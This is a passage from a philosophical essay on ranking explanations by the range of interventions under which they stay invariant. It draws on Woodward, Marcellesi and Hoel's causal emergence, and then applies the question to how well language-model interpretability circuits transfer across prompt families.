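A probability distribution over interventions is more useful here. Once we choose one, the size of any range is the probability that an intervention drawn at random from the distribution falls within it. This is Haavelmo's ratio again, so the problem is to find a distribution we have reason to use.

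### Counting interventions

The simplest measure of a range is the number of interventions in it. Marcellesi (2012), in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, argues that this number can't rank any explanations. For example, a rule relates the position of a car's gear stick to the gear the car is in. If the rule holds when a driver shifts into third with one hand movement, it also holds when she moves her hand very slightly differently. There are infinitely many such movements if the space of possibilities is dense, an assumption Marcellesi takes from David Lewis. So a generalization that is invariant under one intervention is invariant under infinitely many. Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory generalization to be invariant under at least one intervention, so the count is infinite for every explanatory generalization.

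One reply is to count the values that a variable can take instead of the ways of bringing them about. All the hand movements that put the stick in third then count as one intervention, and a car with five forward gears and reverse has six possible interventions. This works for variables with finitely many values, such as variants of a gene or tokens in a model's vocabulary, but only once we have fixed how finely to divide them. Temperature, unlike a gearbox, has no built-in divisions. Suppose a heater has settings called low, medium and high, and one rule holds on low and medium while another holds only on high. The count is two to one in favor of the first rule. If the manufacturer divides "high" into three settings without changing the temperatures the heater can reach, the count becomes three to two in favor of the second.

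We can also measure infinite ranges without counting. The interval from 0 to 1 has as many points as the interval from 0 to 100, since multiplying by 100 matches them one to one, but the second interval is a hundred times as long. Marcellesi's argument therefore seems to me to work against counting and to leave length untouched. (He goes on to consider, and reject, ranking interventions by their importance or variety.)

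### Length depends on the scale

Length runs into a different problem. Suppose one rule about how a structure vibrates holds for periods from 1 to 10 seconds, and another holds for periods from 10 to 100 seconds. The ranges share only an endpoint, so neither contains the other. An engineer could describe the same vibrations by their period, by the logarithm of the period, or by their frequency, which is 1 divided by the period:

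| Scale | Length of the range from 1 to 10 seconds | Length of the range from 10 to 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Period in seconds | 9 | 90 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the period | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency in cycles per second | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Depending on the scale, the second range is ten times as long as the first, equally long, or a tenth as long. All three scales are in common use, and switching between them changes neither the structure nor the two rules.

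Switching from seconds to minutes would not change which of two ranges is longer, because it divides both lengths by 60. A scale that stretches one part of a range more than another can change which is longer. If one range lies inside the other, however, it does so on every scale, so it is always the shorter one.

Haavelmo faced a version of this problem when he wanted to compare how strongly different factors influence an economic variable. He notes that one has to choose changes in each factor that are equally big "according to some standard of judgment", and suggests equal percentages as one such standard. For the vibrating structure, that standard would mean measuring the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, and they would tie.

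Measuring ranges by probability has the same problem. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) extends a close relative of specificity to systems whose states vary continuously, using a uniform distribution over a chosen set of states. But a distribution that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. If we spread probability evenly over periods from 1 to 100 seconds, the range from 10 to 100 gets 91 per cent of it. The same range gets 50 per cent if we spread probability evenly over the logarithms of the periods, and 9 per cent if we spread it evenly over the corresponding frequencies.

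### What all measures agree on

Accepting only the rankings on which all measures agree would avoid the choice of a measure, but it would add no rankings to those the inclusion order already gives, because R(G) lies inside R(H) if and only if R(G) is no larger than R(H) on every measure.

By the definition of a measure, if R(G) lies inside R(H), no measure makes R(G) larger. Now suppose that R(G) does not lie inside R(H). Then there is at least one change, x, under which G holds and H fails. Let m be the point mass at x, which gives a range size 1 if it contains x and size 0 if it doesn't. This counts as a measure, because if any part of a range contains x, so does the whole range. Since m gives R(G) size 1 and R(H) size 0, at least one measure makes R(G) larger.

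A point mass is a strange measure, since it ignores every change except one, and Woodward might deny that it is "properly behaved". If the list of changes is finite, a less extreme measure works. With n changes, we can give x a weight of n and every other change a weight of 1. Every change then counts, but R(G) has a size of at least n and R(H) has a size of at most n − 1. For continuous variables, we can put most of the weight on a small region where G holds and H fails. This fails only when that region has no length, such as a single temperature.

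To rank two explanations whose ranges don't nest, we therefore have to exclude some measures, but the exclusions can be modest. Suppose we agree only that no change deserves more than r times the weight of any other, and that the size of a range is the sum of its weights. Say G holds under a changes where H fails, and H holds under b changes where G fails. The changes that they share add the same amount to both. If w is the smallest weight, G's extra changes add at least a × w and H's add at most b × r × w. G's range is therefore larger on every such measure if

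a > r × b

For the two rules about the chemical reaction, a is 99 and b is 1, so the first rule has the wider range unless someone gives one band at least 99 times the weight of another. This explains why the verdict seemed so obvious, and in lopsided cases like this one, the view that ranges can be measured is right. But the view doesn't help us rank the two circuits for indirect object identification. If we count names and letters as one change each, a and b are both 1, so even a slight difference in weight decides the ranking.

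### When symmetry singles out a measure

Sometimes there is a principled way to choose the weights. If two changes are alike in every respect that matters to the comparison, it would be arbitrary to weight them differently. For example, we could relabel the faces of a fair die in any way without affecting how the die behaves, and only equal weights stay the same under every relabelling. When changes are interchangeable in this sense, the right way to measure a range is to count the changes in it.

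Symmetry can also settle the scale of a continuous variable. Suppose the engineer wants a formula for the size of a range of periods that gives the same rankings in any unit of time. If the weights vary smoothly, she has to weight each period T by Tᵏ for some k. If she also wants the same rankings when she applies the formula to frequencies, k must be −1, because weighting frequencies by their kth power is equivalent to weighting periods by T⁻ᵏ⁻². Weighting by 1/T measures length on the logarithmic scale, so the ranges from 1 to 10 seconds and from 10 to 100 seconds tie.

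But the engineer might have good reason not to want this. If she thinks shifting a range by ten seconds should leave its size unchanged, she has to use ordinary length in seconds, which makes the range from 10 to 100 ten times as wide as the range from 1 to 10. Or she may be studying a bridge on which wind mostly causes vibrations with periods of a few seconds, and see no reason to treat long and short periods alike. She can derive a measure from a symmetry, but she still has to decide whether the symmetry holds for what she is trying to explain.

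Symmetry sometimes supports giving prompts equal weights. Swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout a sentence probably makes no relevant difference to indirect object identification, so it's reasonable to weight the two versions equally. Treating prompts with names and prompts with letters as interchangeable is much harder to justify, because each circuit fails on one kind and passes on the other.

### Equal weights for all interventions

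Researchers most often give every intervention the same probability. This is the maximum-entropy distribution, since no other distribution over the same finite list leaves more uncertainty about which intervention will occur. Researchers have debated this choice most in connection with effective information, which measures how specific a system's present state is to its next state when all present states are equally likely. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) reports that Griffiths and colleagues rediscovered this quantity as causal specificity.

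In 2013, Erik Hoel and his co-authors used effective information to build a theory of "causal emergence". They argued that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. For example, a system with four states might move at random from any of states 1, 2 and 3 to one of those same three, and always stay in state 4 if it starts there. With the four states equally likely, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the present state reduces this to 1.19 bits on average, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B to B. With A and B equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the detailed description.

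However, the weights have changed along with the description. When the four states were equally likely, A had a probability of 3/4. If we keep that figure for the coarse description, its score is 0.81 bits, the same as before. In general, grouping states can't increase this score if the probabilities carry over from the detailed description. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a closely related objection. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, accept that a system's overall effective information shows no causal emergence if one uses the probabilities with which the system's states actually occur. They reply that causal emergence does not depend on this one measure, and they report cases of it on all of the dozen or so measures they examined.

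In the 2025 version, Comolatti and Hoel argue more fully for equal weights. If we used the observed probabilities instead, a system that had settled permanently into one state would have no causal relationships at all. Equal weights let us ask what would have happened in the other states. They are also equivalent to randomizing, which breaks any connection between an intervention and other causes of the outcome. Finally, Comolatti and Hoel consider equally weighted interventions the most informative set, because they put the most entropy into the system.

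The objection to observed probabilities is a good one and fits Woodward's view that invariance concerns hypothetical changes, but it doesn't favour equal weights over other distributions that cover the unobserved states. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) gives the example of a logic gate that copies its own value. To judge that being at 1 now is necessary for being at 1 next, we have to consider what would happen if the gate were at 0, but we would reach the same judgement whether we gave 0 a weight of 50 per cent or 10 per cent. The argument from randomizing doesn't favour equal weights either, because assigning treatments with a biased coin also breaks the connection with other causes, as long as nothing else affects how the coin lands.

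As for informativeness, equal weights maximize uncertainty about the intervention, which isn't the same as maximizing what the intervention reveals about the outcome. In the system with four states, if state 4 has a probability of 1/2 and states 1, 2 and 3 have a probability of 1/6 each, the detailed description scores 1 bit instead of 0.81, as much as the coarse description did.

Critics also ask why equal weights should be correct. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses a critique by Dewhurst and notes that there is no empirical basis for favouring the uniform distribution over others. Hoel has since replaced effective information with a theory based on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. He still recommends equal weights, but says that detecting emergence no longer requires them. That may be enough to defend causal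 emergence, which only requires that some coarse description does better than a detailed one. But to rank incomparable ranges, we need to know which of two particular ranges is larger, and some choice of weights will always reverse the answer.

Comolatti and Hoel admit that equal weights can lead to absurd results. Suppose you ask a friend to water your plant, and the friend forgets and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if your friend had watered it, or if the Queen of England had. If we treat every possible intervention alike, the Queen is as much to blame as your friend. As an alternative, they discuss giving equal weights only to states close to the actual one. For a system of three binary switches set to 001, these could be 001 itself and the three states that differ from it in one switch. They use such local distributions for their main results, but grant that how close a state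 must be remains an open question.

They also argue that equal weights are reasonable if whoever built the model has already limited it to sensible possibilities, such as the states of a known set of logic gates or neurons. For language models, the measured size of a range depends mostly on how the possibilities are limited. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible prompts of five tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. No one would judge a circuit for indirect object identification by its performance on those, so a researcher has to choose a shorter list. If she includes ten kinds of prompt with names and one kind with letters, and weights each kind equally, the circuit that passes only on names has a range ten times the size of the range of the circuit that passes only on letters.

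## The view that some changes matter more than others

Scientists care about some changes more than others. A physicist who learned that a proposed law of magnetism failed whenever someone moved the laboratory ten metres north would probably abandon it, even if it held at every temperature. In his 2000 paper, Woodward concedes that inclusion leaves many pairs of ranges unranked, and proposes a second criterion based on this attitude. Scientists in each field especially want their generalizations to hold under certain kinds of change, which he calls "privileged", and they regard a generalization that does so as more fundamental than one that doesn't. He admits that the idea is easier to illustrate than to characterize precisely.

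He gives no formula, but the simplest version applies the inclusion order to the privileged changes alone. Suppose there are ten possible changes and a science privileges changes 1 and 2. G holds under changes 1, 2 and 3, and H holds under change 1 and changes 4 to 10. Neither range contains the other, and H holds under eight changes while G holds under three. But G holds under both privileged changes and H holds only under change 1, so G ranks higher.

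This method never reverses a ranking based on inclusion. If R(G) lies inside R(H), then H holds under every privileged change that G does, so H ranks at least as high as G. If the two tie on the privileged changes, the other changes can break the tie. The method ranks more pairs because ranges nest more often when there are fewer changes to compare. If coin flips decide where each generalization holds, as before, the chance that one range contains the other rises from 11 per cent with ten changes to 88 per cent with two. The method still can't rank G and H if G holds only under the first privileged change and H only under the second, unless someone decides which of those changes matters more.

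### Symmetries in physics

Physicists expect a fundamental law to keep holding when someone moves the system it describes to another place, runs it at another time, rotates it, or sets the whole system moving at a constant velocity. Woodward points out that these symmetry requirements are also invariance requirements, at least if we treat the transformations as actual changes to the system and not just new ways of describing it. He thinks that physicists at present are unlikely to accept a generalization as a fundamental law if it fails these requirements, whatever its other merits.

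Nobody could have known in advance that these were the right requirements. A bridge that stands here would also stand a mile away on similar ground, but a copy ten times as large in every dimension might collapse, because it would weigh a thousand times as much while the cross-section of its supports would be only a hundred times as large. So the relation between a bridge's shape and whether it stands holds under a change of place but not under a change of size.

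Woodward makes a similar point about Aristotle, who supposedly thought it a law that falling objects move towards the centre of the earth. If laws by definition could not mention particular places, his mistake would have been conceptual, but Woodward considers it more plausible that it was empirical. Physicists long expected fundamental laws to hold equally well for the mirror image of any experiment. They had to withdraw this requirement when a 1957 experiment on radioactive cobalt showed that the weak nuclear force violates it.

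### Information and prices in economics

Microeconomists often assume rational choice theory, which Woodward takes to have two parts: people choose whatever has the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability), and what they value is closely related to their own income or wealth. Drugs and brain surgery can make a selfish person generous, or leave someone preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Economists have mostly ignored such failures of the theory, at least where they are rare. They care much more about whether it holds when people get new information or face different prices.

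Woodward's main example is the Phillips curve, the inverse relation between unemployment and inflation in many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth. Some Keynesian models imply that this relation would hold under at least some policies that change inflation, so a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it would not. As Woodward explains the argument, higher inflation reduces unemployment only if employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a shift in relative prices that favours them. Rational people won't keep making that mistake. A standard textbook equation captures the idea:

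unemployment = u* − k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here u* is the unemployment rate when people's expectations are correct, and k is a positive number. Suppose u* is 6 per cent, k is 0.5, and everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. If the government raises inflation to 6 per cent, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. Once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The curve holds as long as expectations stay fixed, and shifts when they change.

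Suppose a new drug makes a few hundred people choose inconsistently. Rational choice theory fails for those people, while the Phillips curve, the national relation between inflation and unemployment, hardly changes. If everyone's expectations change instead, the Phillips curve fails, but we can assume that rational choice theory still holds. Neither theory's range of invariance contains the other's, but an economist who gives more weight to changes in information will rank rational choice theory higher.

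The Phillips curve is a less clear example than the symmetries, because inflation is one of the curve's own variables. A government that keeps inflation high will almost certainly change what people expect, so the curve fails under many interventions on inflation. That would count against it even if economists treated all changes as equally important.

### Whether importance is objective

Woodward thinks the privileges rest on general empirical discoveries about which relations have proved invariant under which changes. Such discoveries can show that a requirement is reasonable. If physicists had never found a relation that held when they moved a system, it would make little sense to reject a new law for failing that test. A discovery can also count against a requirement, as the cobalt experiment shows, so scientists can be wrong about which changes to privilege.

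But a change isn't important just because some relations hold under it. The law of gravity holds whatever happens to the Dow Jones average, and that doesn't count in the law's favor. We need a further reason to care. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a later blog post by Woodward, suggests that more invariant relations matter because people can apply them in more new situations and use them more widely for manipulation and control. Which situations matter then depends partly on what someone is trying to do. A psychiatrist who studies how drugs alter people's choices has good reason to prioritize the changes that economists ignore. She and an economist could agree on every fact about two generalizations and still rank them in opposite ways.

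So the importance of a change seems to be objective only relative to a subject and its aims. Even within one subject, it may depend on a school of thought. Woodward notes that many microeconomists assume that only generalizations about individuals will hold under changes in information and prices, and he suggests that this assumption might define a certain sort of methodological individualism. An economist who rejects that approach could fairly ask whether its supporters have discovered which changes matter or just agreed on them. This doubt applies less to the symmetries of physics, because physicists have tested them on a great many systems and have given up at least one.

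### Ranges that surround the actual values

Hitchcock and Woodward prefer ranges that the actual values fall squarely within. This preference also gives priority to changes close to the actual values, whatever the science.

Suppose a battery is at 20 degrees. One rule about its voltage holds from 5 to 35 degrees and another holds from 15 to 60. Neither range contains the other, and the second is wider. But the first rule holds for changes of up to 15 degrees in either direction, while the second fails if the battery cools by more than 5, so the first ranks higher under the preference. The preference doesn't settle cases where the nearest limit is equally far away for both rules. For example, a rule that holds from 10 to 50 degrees and one that holds from −10 to 30 both have a limit 10 degrees from the actual temperature, though the first allows more warming and the second more cooling.

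A similar trade-off arises whenever two unbroken ranges of one variable include the actual value but don't nest. One must reach further down and the other further up, because a range that reached at least as far in both directions would contain the other. To rank them, we have to compare how far they extend below the actual value with how far they extend above it, and the result can depend on the scale. The comparison is even harder with two variables. If one rule tolerates a change of 15 degrees in temperature and 5 points in humidity, and another tolerates 5 degrees and 20 points, we need to know how many points of humidity count as much as one degree.

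The preference for nearby changes can also conflict with a science's priorities. Moving a laboratory to another galaxy is a change very far from the actual situation, yet physicists would be alarmed if a fundamental law failed there.

### Breadth and guidance

Two explanations can be hard to rank because each is better in a different respect. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue that philosophers have used "stability", roughly invariance under changes in background conditions, for two different virtues, breadth and guidance. One generalization is broader than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other holds and in some where the other doesn't. It is more guiding if it states a condition that the other needs but leaves out.

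Their example of breadth is a gene that makes people take risks. "This gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and live near somewhere that offers it. "This gene causes risk-taking" holds there and in many other places. Their example of guidance concerns cholesterol, which causes heart disease only in its low-density form. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" are true of exactly the same cases, so neither is broader, but a doctor who knows the second can tell which patients are at risk.

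The two virtues can favour different generalizations. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with variant A of a gene. Among patients with variant B it cures some and harms others, and no one can give a usable description of which. Compare these two claims:

- The treatment causes recovery.
- Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery.

The first claim is broader, because it also covers the patients with variant B who recover. The second is more guiding, because it excludes the group in which the treatment is dangerous. In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients have variant A and all would recover if treated. Of the 40 with variant B, 15 would recover and 25 would get worse. A doctor who relies on the first claim and treats everyone cures 75 patients and harms 25, while one who relies on the second and treats only patients with variant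 A cures 60 and harms none. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether one cares more about maximizing the treatment's benefits or minimizing its harms.

Here the first claim's range contains the second's, so the first ranks higher by inclusion. Giving certain changes more weight could at most make the two claims tie, but ranking them by guidance puts the second higher. Anyone who counts guidance towards depth therefore has to accept that a generalization with a strictly wider range may not be deeper.

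We can also use breadth to rank explanations whose what-if questions don't overlap. Pregnancy sometimes causes blood clots in the lungs by causing thrombosis (a clot in a vein), which also has other causes, such as smoking. An explanation that cites pregnancy answers questions about what would have happened without the pregnancy, while one that cites thrombosis answers questions about what would have happened without the thrombosis. Blanchard and colleagues argue that Hitchcock and Woodward therefore have no clear reason to call the thrombosis explanation deeper, although its generalization holds in more circumstances. More generally, they think Hitchcock and Woodward's account can accommodate guidance but not breadth.

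None of this settles how to rank background ranges that do not nest. Blanchard and colleagues set that problem aside, noting that such comparisons may be impossible without a way to measure the number and relative importance of the circumstances.

### Marcellesi's frozen water

After rejecting a count of interventions, Marcellesi considers in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* the proposal that a generalization is deeper if it holds under more important interventions. He objects that this proposal conflicts with the norm of proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A cause is proportional to its effect if we describe it at the level of detail that matters to the effect. Marcellesi's example is to explain why a sample of water in a freezer is frozen rather than liquid.

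Two rules about freezing water show how the conflict arises. A coarse rule relates whether the water is frozen to whether it is below zero, and a fine rule gives its state at each exact temperature. If the freezer is at −17.3 degrees, the water is frozen because it is below zero, according to the coarse rule, or because it is at −17.3, according to the fine rule. The first explanation seems better, because the water would also have frozen at −17.2 or −30.

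Weighting changes by importance doesn't support this verdict. The fine rule holds under every change of temperature that the coarse rule holds under, so it does at least as well however we rate the importance of the changes. Marcellesi then considers the reply that depth depends on the variety of interventions. This reply makes the problem worse, because we can use the fine rule to answer a separate question for every temperature and the coarse rule to answer only two. He concludes that Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth is inadequate.

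If the objection works, it also counts against ranking by inclusion, which doesn't put the coarse rule ahead either. The objection is therefore a problem for any view on which a generalization's range determines how well it explains, not just for views that rank changes by importance.

### Depth and proportionality as separate virtues

One reply is that depth and proportionality are different virtues, so an explanation can be better in one respect but not the other. Franklin-Hall, a critic of Woodward's account, describes proportionality in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) as strictly a supplement to the 2003 version of that account. Marcellesi could answer that Hitchcock and Woodward treat "depth", "quality" and "goodness" as synonyms, so anything that makes an explanation better makes it deeper. But they also say that it might be natural to regard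 accuracy as a virtue distinct from depth, and someone who accepts that can hardly object to treating proportionality the same way.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, distinguishes proportionality from stability. On his account, proportionality concerns how fully a causal claim captures the conditions under which the effect varies. He illustrates it with Yablo's example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. "The scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true, but "the red colour caused the pecking" is more proportional, because the first claim leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. The two claims could still be equally stable, for instance if the pigeon pecks at red targets in any weather and at any time of day.

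Woodward had to revise his definition because of a counterexample from Franklin-Hall. She considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every difference in this variable goes with a difference in pecking, as the old definition required. But someone who knew only this couldn't say what the pigeon would do if it saw crimson or green. On the new definition, we should prefer the causal claim that more fully represents what the effect depends on, without implying dependence that doesn't exist.

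Woodward applies this to a rule that lists every shade of colour and gives the pigeon's response to each. He finds it as proportional as the rule about red, since it captures the same dependence, and says that at worst it is less economical. The fine rule about water is likewise as proportional as the coarse rule, because it includes the information that the water freezes at every temperature below zero. An explanation that mentioned only −17.3 degrees would be deficient.

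Woodward was answering other critics, but if he is right, Marcellesi's conflict disappears, and we can no longer say that the coarse rule is better. Once we know whether the water is below zero, its exact temperature makes no further difference to whether it is frozen, and Woodward argues that in such cases we may use the coarser description because it is no worse. Blanchard and colleagues discuss nearly the same example but call the fine-grained detail a vice, because the cited cause isn't proportional to the effect.

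We can decide whether some changes matter more than others without settling this dispute. The two rules agree about every temperature, so whichever side is right, they hold in the same cases and differ in how they describe the cause. Marcellesi has a good case that a good explanation depends on more than range. But he hasn't shown that importance is the wrong way to compare two generalizations when each holds somewhere the other fails.

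### What a science needs before it can privilege changes

If Woodward is right about why some changes matter more than others, a science needs a record of which relations have held under which changes. The record has to cover enough cases to show that a requirement can be met and that it excludes some candidates. Researchers also need to agree on what they are trying to explain, or they will end up like the economist and the psychiatrist.

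Physicists could demand that laws hold everywhere because they had found laws that did. Research on neural network circuits seems to have only the beginnings of such a record. Some changes look like natural candidates, such as swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout a sentence, which resembles a symmetry. The change from names to letters is harder to classify. Each of Rai and colleagues' two circuits fails on the other's prompts. This might mean that researchers should look for a circuit that holds under both kinds of prompt, or that the model handles the two kinds differently and no small circuit could hold under both. We can't tell which from one task in one small model.

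It would also be a mistake to give more weight to the changes under which the best-known circuits happen to hold, since that would favour those circuits over any later rival. But circuit researchers can build a record much faster than economists could. They can run thousands of changes on the same network and restore it exactly after each one, whereas no one can rerun a decade of inflation with different expectations. Until they have done this for many tasks and models, a researcher who calls one kind of prompt more important than another will have to justify that choice by explaining what she wants the circuit for.

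## Circuits tested on different prompts

The comparison of names with letters in GPT-2 small is one of 136 comparisons that Rai and colleagues made. Each circuit failed on the other's prompts in only seven of them. That number depends heavily on how one defines failure and on how many kinds of prompt one tests. It is also often unclear whether a failure comes from the model or from the method used to find the circuit.

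### The transfer experiment

Rai and colleagues used four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding, addition ("10 + 50 =") and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". In sequence completion, a list of names repeats and the model has to supply the next name.

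Each task has several prompt families, which keep the task the same but change its complexity, syntax or domain. There are 32 families: seven for indirect object identification, 17 for entity binding, five for addition and three for sequence completion. Some prompts for indirect object identification have three people instead of two, or an extra sentence in which Mary talks on the phone. Eight of the entity-binding families list eight objects in eight boxes and differ only in which position the prompt asks about.

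Each family had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 others for testing it. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rai and colleagues excluded a model from any task it did badly, so GPT-2 small has no results for entity binding, and only Llama has results for addition. They compared two families only if they differed by a single kind of change. This gave 137 pairs, and they dropped one involving coloured boxes because its scores were too unstable.

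They found the circuits with the faster search method mentioned earlier, which Hanna and colleagues introduced under the name edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It estimates each edge's effect from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a very small change. A gradient at the original prompt alone can mislead, because an output that barely responds to a small change may still respond to a large one. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the original and corrupted prompts:

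score of an edge = (z′ − z) · (average gradient at the input of the later node)

Here z and z′ are the earlier node's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts. Rai and colleagues built each circuit from the top-ranked 5 per cent of edges.

Write f(i, j) for the faithfulness, on family j, of the circuit found on family i. To test whether circuit i transfers to family j, they compared it with j's own circuit on the same test prompts:

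shortfall = f(j, j) − f(i, j)

Some shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts. Each family's noise floor estimates how much. It is the 95th percentile of the differences between its own circuit's scores on two random resamples of the family's test prompts, over 2,000 repetitions. The median floor was 0.056. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two families' floors. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letters and the letter circuit scores 0.83, a shortfall of 0.27. The shortfall in the other direction is 0.13. The larger floor for this pair is 0.04, so both transfers fail.

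| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures are large. On Qwen, the circuit for first-position questions scores 0.27 on eighth-position questions, for which the eighth-position circuit scores 0.93. (Rai and colleagues describe this in their main text as a fall from 0.93 on first-position questions, but their full results give 0.80 for the circuit's score there.)

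### The outcomes as ranges

Suppose a circuit's range includes a family if the circuit does as well there as the family's own circuit, allowing for noise. Each circuit's range then includes the family it came from. If each of two circuits transfers to the other's family, they have the same range on those two families. If only one transfers, its range strictly contains the other's, and if neither does, the ranges are incomparable. By this definition, about 5 per cent of the pairs are incomparable, 63 per cent are strictly nested and 32 per cent have the same range.

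If failures in the two directions were independent, we'd expect more incomparable pairs than this. Of the 272 transfers, 100 failed, so about 18 pairs would have failed both ways. Some circuits seem to be consistently better than others, which makes ranges nest.

The incomparable pairs are also unevenly spread. Indirect object identification has four of the seven, but only 21 of the 136 pairs overall. Three of those four pair names with letters, one in each model, and the fourth, on Llama, pairs three-person prompts with prompts that have the extra sentence. The three entity-binding cases all involve the eighth position, paired with the third and fourth on Qwen and with the first on Llama.

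Rai and colleagues offer two interpretations of one-way transfer. One family's mechanism may include the other's, or the two mechanisms may be distinct and partly overlap. In either case, the ranges nest on the two tested families. But if the mechanisms only partly overlap, the circuit with the apparently narrower range may well pass on some third family where the other fails.

Judging a circuit by how far it falls short of another circuit gives odd results when either one overshoots the full model's effect. On Qwen, the eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 on third-position questions, very close to the full model's behaviour, but it counts as a failure because the third-position circuit scores 1.08. The Qwen circuit for lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, almost double the full model's effect, and counts as a success because it has no shortfall.

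With a fixed standard of 0.8 instead, the published scores give only three incomparable pairs out of 136: names against letters on Llama and Qwen, and first against eighth position on Llama. With a standard of 0.9 there are six. But a low count doesn't always mean that the circuits perform well. Four of the pairs in GPT-2 small tie at 0.8 because neither circuit passes on either family.

### An order built from the scores

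The eight position circuits on Qwen are a good example because Rai and colleagues tested each one on all eight positions. Each column below is a circuit, and each row is the position that the test prompts ask about.

| Tested on | 1st circuit | 2nd circuit | 3rd circuit | 4th circuit | 5th circuit | 6th circuit | 7th circuit | 8th circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
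| Position 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Position 3 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Position 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Position 5 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Position 6 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Position 7 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
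| Position 8 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

To get the ranges, we choose a required score and list the positions on which each circuit reaches it:

| Circuit | Range at 0.80 | Range at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1, 2 | none |
| 2nd | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4, 6 |
| 3rd | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| 4th | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| 5th | 2 | none |
| 6th | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| 7th | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
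| 8th | 1 to 8 | 1 to 6, 8 |

At 0.80 every range contains or equals every other, so inclusion ranks all eight circuits, with ties:

5th < 1st < 6th < 2nd = 3rd = 4th < 7th = 8th

At 0.90 the order is:

1st = 5th < 2nd < 3rd = 4th = 6th < 7th and 8th, which are unranked

The stricter standard does not rank the top two circuits against each other, which is where a researcher looking for the deepest explanation would most want a ranking. The misses that prevent a ranking are small, 0.08 for the seventh-position circuit on eighth-position questions and 0.04 for the eighth-position circuit on seventh-position questions.

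In both lists, any high score counts as a pass. If we also reject circuits that overshoot, by requiring a score between 0.80 and 1.20, the ranges of the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth circuits no longer include the first position. The second and third circuits then hold on positions 1 to 7 and the seventh and eighth on positions 2 to 8, so neither group's range contains the other's. With this requirement, eight of the 28 pairs are incomparable, although four of those depend on counting the first circuit's 0.80 on its own prompts as a pass.

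### Adding prompt families

Most of the 136 results come from testing two circuits on two families, which is unlikely to reveal incomparability. Testing on more families can show that ranges that seemed nested are incomparable, but never the reverse. This happens repeatedly in the Llama results for the same eight positions. For example, the first-position circuit scores 0.97 on first-position questions and 0.88 on third-position ones, while the third-position circuit scores 0.59 and 0.93. With a standard of 0.8, the first circuit's range contains the third's on those two families. But on eighth-position questions the first circuit scores 0.52 and the third scores 0.85, so over all eight positions neither range contains the other. Of the 28 pairs, one is incomparable when we test each pair only on its own two families, and seven are when we test each pair on all eight (counting scores of 0.80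 as passes). The number could be much higher across the ways people actually phrase the task, since eight positions in a single sentence pattern cover very few of them.

### Other studies of circuits across prompts

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found several mechanisms for indirect object identification. For each attention head involved, they identified the earlier components that caused it to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clusters, depending on whether the giver or the recipient comes first in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from EleutherAI, the circuits cluster by surface wording, such as "While" versus "Then".

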